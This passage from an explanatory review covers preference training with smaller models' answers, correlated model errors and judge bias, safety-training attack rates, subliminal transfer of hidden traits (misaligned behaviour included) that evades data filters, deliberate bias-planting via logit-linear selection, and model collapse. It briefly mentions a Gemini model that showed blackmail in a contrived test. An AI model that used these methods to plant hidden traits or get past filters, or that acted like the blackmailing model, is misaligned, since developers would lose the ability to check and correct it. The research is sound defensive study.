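| 7B | 55.6% | 56.3% | 54.6% | 52.7% | 57.4–58.5% |
| 14B | 60.2% | 60.9% | 59.6% | 58.2% | 61.6–62.6% |
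| 32B | 62.9% | 64.5% | 63.9% | 63.1% | 64.7–65.5% |
| 72B | 65.2% | 65.0% | 65.9% | 65.1% | 66.7–67.5% |

In all 18 combinations of a student and a smaller model, the smaller model's errors worked better as rejected answers than either kind of the student's own errors. For the 7B and 14B students, DPO with their own errors was worse than no DPO. For the 72B student, even errors from a model with half a billion parameters worked better than its own. Smaller models from a different family also worked, as rejected programs from three small Llama models gave better results than the students' own in all nine cases the team tried.

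Replacing the original 14B model's errors with those of Llama 3.2 1B, a quarter at a time, raised the 14B student's score from 59.73% to 61.58%, 62.04%, 62.67% and finally 63.28%. The first quarter brought more than half of the gain, so a developer who already has pairs with the student's own mistakes could get much of the benefit by replacing only some of those mistakes.

The results are weaker for maths, where the chosen answers were correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, students up to 32B scored higher with rejected answers from any smaller Qwen model than with their own errors. The 72B student scored 91.8% with its own errors and 91.5% to 91.7% with rejected answers from three of the four smaller Qwen models. Scores this high leave little room for a difference to show.

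Smaller models also need less compute. Cai and colleagues estimate compute from the number of parameters and the length of the text. By this estimate, using a smaller model cuts the compute for rejected programs by a factor of 2 to 108, with the largest saving when a 0.5B model writes them for the 72B student. Real savings can be much smaller. The 0.5B model needs an estimated 1/24 of the compute of the 14B model, but on the same kind of hardware it took about half the GPU time, 1.22 hours against 2.37. One reason is that its rejected programs were longer, averaging 467 tokens against 240 to 305 for the other models. The 1.5B model was the fastest, at 0.53 hours.

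### What makes a rejected answer useful

Cai and colleagues attribute their result to the way DPO trains on the contrast between the two answers in a pair, so that whatever the answers share cancels out. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest number, except that it returns zero when all the numbers are negative. Contrasting the correct program with the first wrong one strengthens the student's tendency to return the largest number. The second wrong program already does this for most lists, so that part cancels and the student learns only not to return zero when all the numbers are negative.

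A capable student mostly makes mistakes of the second kind, and after imitating GPT-4o its wrong programs resemble GPT-4o's correct ones even more. The team expresses the value of a source of rejected answers, compared with some other source, as

$$\kappa = a\,(1 - 2c)$$

where a is how strongly its answers move the student along the direction that would improve its performance most, forwards or backwards, and c is the share of that movement that goes backwards. A source with a = 1 and c = 0.25 has a value of 0.5, and at c = 0.5 the value is zero however large a is. The formula comes from a simplified model of DPO that holds near the start of training. Nobody can measure a and c directly, so the team altered the rejected programs in ways that should change the value and looked at the results.

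In one set of tests, they assigned each rejected program to a different task and renamed its main function to fit. In a second version, they also shuffled the words and symbols of those programs, so the code was no longer valid. In a third, they replaced the programs with gibberish of the same length.

| Student | More imitation, no DPO | Gibberish | Shuffled code | Program from another task | Program from the same task |
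|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3% | 57.4% | 57.9% | 58.6% | 58.5% |
| 14B | 60.9% | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.0% | 62.6% |
| 32B | 64.5% | 64.5% | 65.2% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| 72B | 65.0% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 67.5% |

Gibberish was no better than further imitation except for the 7B student, so the rejected answer has to contain something relevant. It doesn't have to be a wrong answer to the same question, since programs from another task gave most of the benefit and even shuffled code helped a little. Many of the differences in the table are small. Runs with nearly the same set-up elsewhere in the study differ by up to half a point, so a single gap of that size is weak evidence. But the order of gibberish, shuffled code and real programs is the same for all four students, which is harder to attribute to chance.

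Strangely, a student writes better programs after learning to avoid scrambled code. It may be learning to avoid the small model's general tendencies, such as which functions and constructions it uses, in favour of GPT-4o's. It can't be learning about particular errors, because scrambled text doesn't contain any.

The second property the team examined was the probability the student assigns to the rejected answer. On average, the trained 14B student assigned a probability of 92% to each token of its own wrong programs, 80% to each token of the original 14B model's wrong programs, and 68% to each token of the 0.5B model's. For every student, sources with less probable answers tended to give better results, and the correlations between probability and results ranged from −0.75 to −0.97.

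That correlation could reflect the size of the source model, so the researchers also varied probability within a single source. Each source model wrote eight wrong programs per task, and the researchers picked one with low probability under the 14B student, one at random, or one with high probability. They kept only tasks where the three picks passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With the 1.5B model's programs, the student scored 63.1% using low-probability picks, 62.4% using random ones and 61.9% using high-probability ones. Low-probability picks led to higher scores than high-probability ones for all five sources, by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

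However, probability explains only a small part of the advantage. The improbable picks from the original 14B model and the random picks from the 3B model were equally probable to the student, but the 14B picks gave 59.9% and the 3B picks gave 62.9%, so the 3B model's mistakes must also be useful for another reason. They may be more basic, like returning the smallest number instead of the largest, but the study doesn't sort the errors by type.

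The account fits other results. Olmo 3's rejected answers came from a 0.6B model, and Geng and colleagues found that a student got worse when trained on answers from a 72B model paired with answers from a 32B model, both much better than its own.

### The case for the student's own answers

Many developers nevertheless prefer to include the student's own answers, called on-policy data. Answers by other models are off-policy. The argument for on-policy data is that it lets training change what the student actually does, whereas lowering the probability of an answer the student would never have written has little effect. Tülu 3 mixed answers from its own fine-tuned model with those of other models, and reported that this worked better than using other models' answers alone.

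*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) draws answers with equal probability from the student and from an existing preference dataset, and finds that the mixture works better than either source alone. It also reports that on-policy data is especially good for maths and code, but Cai and colleagues found that the student's own errors did worst in those two subjects.

The experiments differ in several ways that could account for this. The most important is probably whether the student's own answers are used as chosen or rejected ones. In Tülu 3 and *SIMPLEMIX*, the student's own answer can be the chosen one. DPO can then make the student's good answers more likely relative to its bad ones without teaching it to write like another model. Cai and colleagues always took the chosen answer from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 and used the student's answers only as rejected ones. A student's own answers could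 therefore be valuable as chosen answers but poor as rejected ones. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family, which helped, though by only 0.4 points. Cai and colleagues also cite a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that the quality of the chosen answer often matters more than either its contrast with the rejected answer or the use of on-policy data.

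The stage before DPO also differs. Cai and colleagues' students had imitated tens of thousands of answers by the model that wrote the chosen ones, which made their mistakes resemble those answers. In all four rows of the results on code, errors from before this imitation stage worked better than errors from after it. The mistakes of a student that hasn't imitated the same teacher would differ more from the chosen answers, so the disadvantage of using them might shrink or disappear.

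Code and open questions also differ in how reliably answers can be labeled. Unit tests guarantee that a rejected program is wrong, even if it is almost right. Open questions have no such check, and a much weaker model's answers may allow the kind of style shortcut that Curci and colleagues described. Mixing in the student's own answers weakens that shortcut.

The studies may disagree partly because they measure success differently. Cai and colleagues' main results use programs sampled with some randomness. The advantage of smaller models' errors disappeared when the 72B student always wrote its most probable program. It then passed 68.3% of the time after training with the original 72B model's errors and 68.1% to 68.6% with the smaller models' errors. For the 14B student, training against its own latest errors gave 63.3% without randomness and 58.2% with it, a drop of 5 points, compared with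 less than 2 when the errors came from the 3B model. Lowering the probability of programs that the student was likely to write seems to spread its choices over many others, some of them worse, while leaving its first choice mostly unchanged. A smaller model's errors would therefore help less when users always get the most probable answer than when a developer samples many answers, as in reinforcement learning.

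## Errors and traits a student inherits from the family

When a larger model's answer is chosen over a smaller model's, the student can learn to avoid the smaller model's mistakes, except those the larger model's answer repeats. The student can also pick up habits from the family's answers that nobody meant to teach, including some that aren't visible in the text.

### Mistakes that both models make

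In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. They left out questions both got right, because two accurate models agree on those even if they have nothing else in common.

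When both models in a pair answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a low baseline, since even unrelated models can choose the same wrong option if it is more plausible than the others. On HuggingFace, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to agreement, and sharing a base architecture added another 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies and architectures.

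Suppose a larger model answers 70 of 100 prompts correctly and its smaller sibling answers 50 correctly. The table shows one way their answers could combine, using the Helm rate of agreement for the prompts that both get wrong. Every label marks the larger model's answer as preferred.

| Larger model | Smaller model | Prompts | What the pair teaches about the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | Nothing |
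| Right | Wrong | 25 | To prefer it |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | To avoid it |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | 15 | Nothing |
| Wrong | Wrong, different answer | 10 | To prefer one wrong answer to another |

On the 25 prompts that both models get wrong, even a perfect judge could not choose the right answer, because neither model wrote it. If the two answers are identical, their terms in the DPO loss cancel and the pair has no effect. Two different wrong answers may still help if the larger model's is closer to the truth.

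Shared errors also make the labels cleaner, though they leave more errors that the pairs can't correct. If the same two models made their errors independently, only the larger would be right on 35 prompts and only the smaller on 15. Correct labels would still outnumber wrong ones by 20, but 30% of the labels would be wrong instead of 17%. But both models would also fail on fewer prompts, 15 instead of 25. Imitation risks passing on more errors, because a student that copies the larger model is trained on all 30 of that model's wrong answers.

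Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a finer measure of similarity, which also takes the models' probabilities into account:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is how often two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The term c_exp is the rate for two unrelated models that give the right option the same average probabilities as these two. If both models give the right one of four options a probability of 0.6 on average, c_exp is 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or 0.41. If they agree 70% of the time, κ_p is 0.49. A κ_p of zero means the models agree no more often than their accuracy implies.

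Nine models judged the free-form answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. The correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for each model's accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of its 7B sibling's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Work by Kim, Garg and colleagues suggests that judges favor similar models because they mark the mistakes they share as correct.

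Similarity between models' mistakes also affected training. Goel and colleagues trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, using 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The students improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed from their supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Each student imitated a single supervisor's labels, so the numbers don't carry over directly to preference pairs, but the reason, that a student has little to learn from a supervisor with the same knowledge, probably does.

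Developers can choose a judge or second teacher from another family as a safeguard, but this may become less effective as models improve. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. For maths and code, developers can avoid this problem by using checks that don't depend on a model's knowledge, such as known solutions and unit tests. For other tasks, they can measure a judge's error rate for each model it assesses on a sample with known answers, as Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend.

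### Safety training on answers from several models

Curci and colleagues found that students trained on one pair of teachers may learn to recognise which teacher wrote an answer instead of which answer is better. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same problem in safety training, with much larger consequences. Their students were six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each student first learned to imitate 50,000 general and 50,000 safety-related answers, and was then trained with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts with answers from various sources.

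In some datasets, GPT-4o or a larger open model wrote the chosen answer and the student wrote the rejected one. In another, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from those written by a pool of 11 models. In the last kind, the student wrote all the answers and the reward model ranked them. The team then gave each student 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. GPT-4o rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and an answer rated 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the share of successful attacks, so lower is better.

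| Student | GPT-4o over student | Larger models over student | Best over worst of 11 models | Student's own best over worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 47% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 50% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 33% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 62% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 66% | 69% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 68% | 39% | 29% |

Building preference pairs from the student's own ranked answers gave the best results, while always preferring the larger model's answer gave some of the worst. The same methods scored nearly equally on five general benchmarks, so a developer who tested only general ability would not have noticed the difference.

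Wang and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that students learned to tell which model wrote an answer. First, when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, yet the students remained unsafe. The loss fell slowly with the students' own answers. Second, a simple linear classifier trained to separate chosen from rejected answers did so almost perfectly when GPT-4o wrote the chosen ones, but its scores for the student's own best and worst answers overlapped. Across students and datasets, the safest results came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that are very hard to separate may differ too little in safety for students to learn from them.

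The team couldn't find out which cue the students used. They went back to a dataset that paired answers chosen by people with rejected answers from the student. Attacks using this dataset had succeeded 51% of the time. The rate was 49% when the team matched the lengths of the two answers, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt.

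Shortcuts are probably only part of the explanation, because the datasets also differed in how they labelled the answers. Where GPT-4o or a larger model always wrote the chosen answer, nobody checked that that answer was safer. If the student refused a harmful request and the larger model complied, compliance was still labelled as the better answer. Averaged over the six students, attacks succeeded 55% of the time with larger models' answers, 22% with the checked pool and 14% with the students' own checked answers. Most of the improvement therefore came with the reward model's check, and the rest with the move to a single writer.

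The last step also depends on how attack success is measured. Under a cruder test, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase, the pool of 11 models did better than the student's own answers for five students and tied for the sixth. The strongest conclusion is that developers need to check the answers in safety pairs directly. Before training, they can also run a linear classifier on the pairs, which takes little compute and shows whether the writer's identity predicts the label too well.

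### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, for example, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named the teacher's favourite far more often than a student trained on numbers from an ordinary model. They found similar effects when the training data was code or written reasoning, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour.

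*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the animal result with Qwen2.5 7B. The effect could be large. After training on numbers from a teacher that admired Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could hardly tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so a filter that looks for suspicious numbers would probably fail.

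The effect varied with the trait, the task and the model. Chess moves carried traits less well than numbers did. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. Gemma 3 4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none. Van der Weijden and colleagues don't know why Ministral was so little affected.

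### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. A simplified version shows the idea. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that fine-tuning on a trait moved the teacher by a small amount d, to θ₀ + d. Let J describe how much the model's outputs on the unrelated task change when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

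$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where η is the size of the step. The product d · Δ measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction. It can't be negative, whatever the task, so the student never moves away from the trait and usually moves somewhat towards it.

If a model has two weights and one output, the trait moved the teacher by (0.3, 0.1), and J is (1, 2), then the teacher's output is 0.5 higher. With η = 1, imitation moves the student by (0.5, 1.0). The dot product of the two moves, d · Δ, is 0.25, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction. If the student had started from other weights and its output had been 1 higher than the teacher's, then with the same J, imitation would move it by (−1, −2), away from the trait. Without a shared start, the difference between the outputs reflects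 the trait and every other difference between the two models.

The theorem covers one small training step and doesn't predict how large the effect will be. It also assumes that the trait changed the teacher's weights, which isn't true of a teacher that was only told to love owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for that case. An instruction such as "you love cats" acts much like adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity, and the student learns a similar direction from the numbers. Adding the teacher's direction to the model that wrote the training data made students name cats about 20 times as often as the original model did. Removing the direction the student learned eliminated nearly all of the effect.

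Models of different sizes in a family can't have the same starting weights, because their weight matrices have different shapes. Models post-trained from the same base, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, do share them. The theorem therefore applies when a student learns from another version of its own base model, but not when it learns from a larger model in the family.

Traits can still pass between siblings, but much more weakly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small base models that shared some features but not others. They counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows how common these runs were and how much the probability typically rose in them.

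| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the smaller shares are well above chance, so a shared start isn't strictly necessary. But many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

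Tang and colleagues found wider transfer when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, which included Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Some of this transfer is easier to explain, because the probabilities the student learns from include the teacher's higher probability for "bear". In a related test that left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from the 160M model to the 410M one.

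### How training settings change the effect

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The rank sets the size of the addition. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that students picked up traits best at intermediate ranks and not at all when training changed every weight. The effect also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model). One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 13% when the system prompt was empty.

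Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the pattern across ranks to the learning rate, which needs a different setting at each rank. With the best learning rate for each, the effect weakened steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. Full training could also pass on the trait, but it needed far more data. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer with full training, in a very small model, so LoRA makes the effect much stronger but isn't required.

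LoRA, penalties on large weight changes and additional training examples normally help developers prevent unwanted side effects, but here all three strengthened the hidden trait. Feng and colleagues suggest that these restrictions push the student towards simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to reproduce the teacher's numbers.

### Hidden traits in preference pairs and scores

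Preference data can carry traits even if the biased model writes none of the answers. A method called logit-linear selection starts with an existing set of pairs and gives each one a score:

$$w = \big[\ln \pi(y_w \mid x, b) - \ln \pi(y_l \mid x, b)\big] - \big[\ln \pi(y_w \mid x) - \ln \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here π is the selecting model and b is an instruction that gives it a bias. If the chosen answer's lead in log-probability over the rejected answer grows from 2 to 5 when the model receives the instruction, the score is 3. Training a student with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs can give it the bias, even though the pairs look ordinary. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the transfer was stronger with a larger β, which holds the student closer to its reference model, and did not occur with a small β.

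These experiments select for a bias on purpose, so they show that a student can inherit one, but not how often this usually happens. A developer who filters a family's answers with a judge from the same family also selects by one model's preferences, but nobody has measured how much those preferences pass to the student by accident. Labels based on model size involve no such selection. If DPO works as it does in the simple classifier, traits that the two models have equally should largely cancel, leaving those that are stronger in the larger model.

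A student can pick up a judge's preferences from its scores, without seeing any text the judge wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen students write invented words or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored the results. The students' preferences shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by several per cent. The judge was a copy of the student's base model. When Kim and Choi used a judge from the other family instead, they detected no transfer.

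Using teachers and judges with a different base model is therefore the simplest precaution, but it doesn't always work. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference answered ordinary requests, and students from other families picked up the preference even after an AI judge had filtered the answers. Feng and colleagues note that people and AI judges who later read the data could often identify the preference, so part of this transfer comes from hints in the text that the filter missed.

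*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes two other defences. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds the instruction that produced the trait to each training example, so the student can learn the pattern as a response to the instruction instead of changing its own preferences. This requires knowing the trait in advance. Consensus decoding combines models trained on several datasets for the same task and suppresses a trait that only a minority of the datasets carry. It keeps the trait out of the answers but doesn't stop the individual models from learning it.

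Developers have also found filtering disappointing outside these artificial tests. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* examines three "hereditary traits" that other models didn't have, in a Gemini model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. Removing fine-tuning examples that showed an unwanted trait often worked surprisingly poorly. The researchers consider seven possible reasons, so it is too early to blame subliminal learning.

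Because filters can fail, developers also need to test the trained student. Feng and colleagues recommend both asking about a preference directly and counting how often it appears in answers to everyday requests, since many of their students gave an unrelated answer when asked directly but still mentioned the animal in stories.

### Repeated training on the models' own text

A model family can gradually lose information when each version generates training data for the next. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that successive models, each trained on the previous one's output, first lose the rare parts of the original data and then become repetitive. Researchers call this model collapse.

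Sampling alone can make a rare fact disappear over successive generations of models. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and each generation learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that the fact is missing from the first set is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Once it is missing, later generations cannot recover it. The chance that it has disappeared after ten generations is about 84%.

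This example assumes that each generation's text replaces the previous text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out that developers can keep the original data and add the new text to it. In their experiments, models trained on the growing mixture did not collapse.

A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose that each generation estimates an average from its data, then produces a new batch of data around that estimate. Each batch is the same size and adds an independent random error with variance v. If the new batch replaces the old data, the errors add up, and after T generations the variance is Tv. If the developer keeps all the batches, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the data, so its error moves the estimate by only 1/k as much. The variance is then

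$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{T^2}\right) < 1.65\,v$$

After 100 generations, the variance is 100v if new data replaces the old and about 1.63v if the data accumulates. Keeping the old data stops the error from growing without limit, but the estimate is still worse than one made from the same amount of real data.

Later work agrees that replacing real data with synthetic data leads to collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves this for normally distributed data and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

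Researchers disagree more about mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with the finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that error stays below a limit, because "collapse" means something different in each. If a fixed share of the data is wrong in a consistent way, more data of the same kind won't remove the error, so the error stops falling at some level but doesn't have to grow. Developers mainly need to know how high that level is, which depends on how good the synthetic text is.

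Synthetic text can also be better than the text it is added to. Qwen2.5 scored higher than Qwen2, although Qwen2 models had written some of its pretraining text. The proofs of collapse are strongest when unchecked model output replaces the original data, which Qwen2.5's developers didn't do. But the higher scores don't show that rare knowledge survived, because benchmark averages barely reflect facts that hardly any question tests.

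The standard safeguard is to keep human-written data in the training mixture. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that training on synthetic text from only a few sources makes a model more fragile than training on synthetic text from many, which is a reason not to take all the synthetic text from one family. Developers can also test rare facts and less common languages separately after each generation, since models are likely to lose those before the average score falls.
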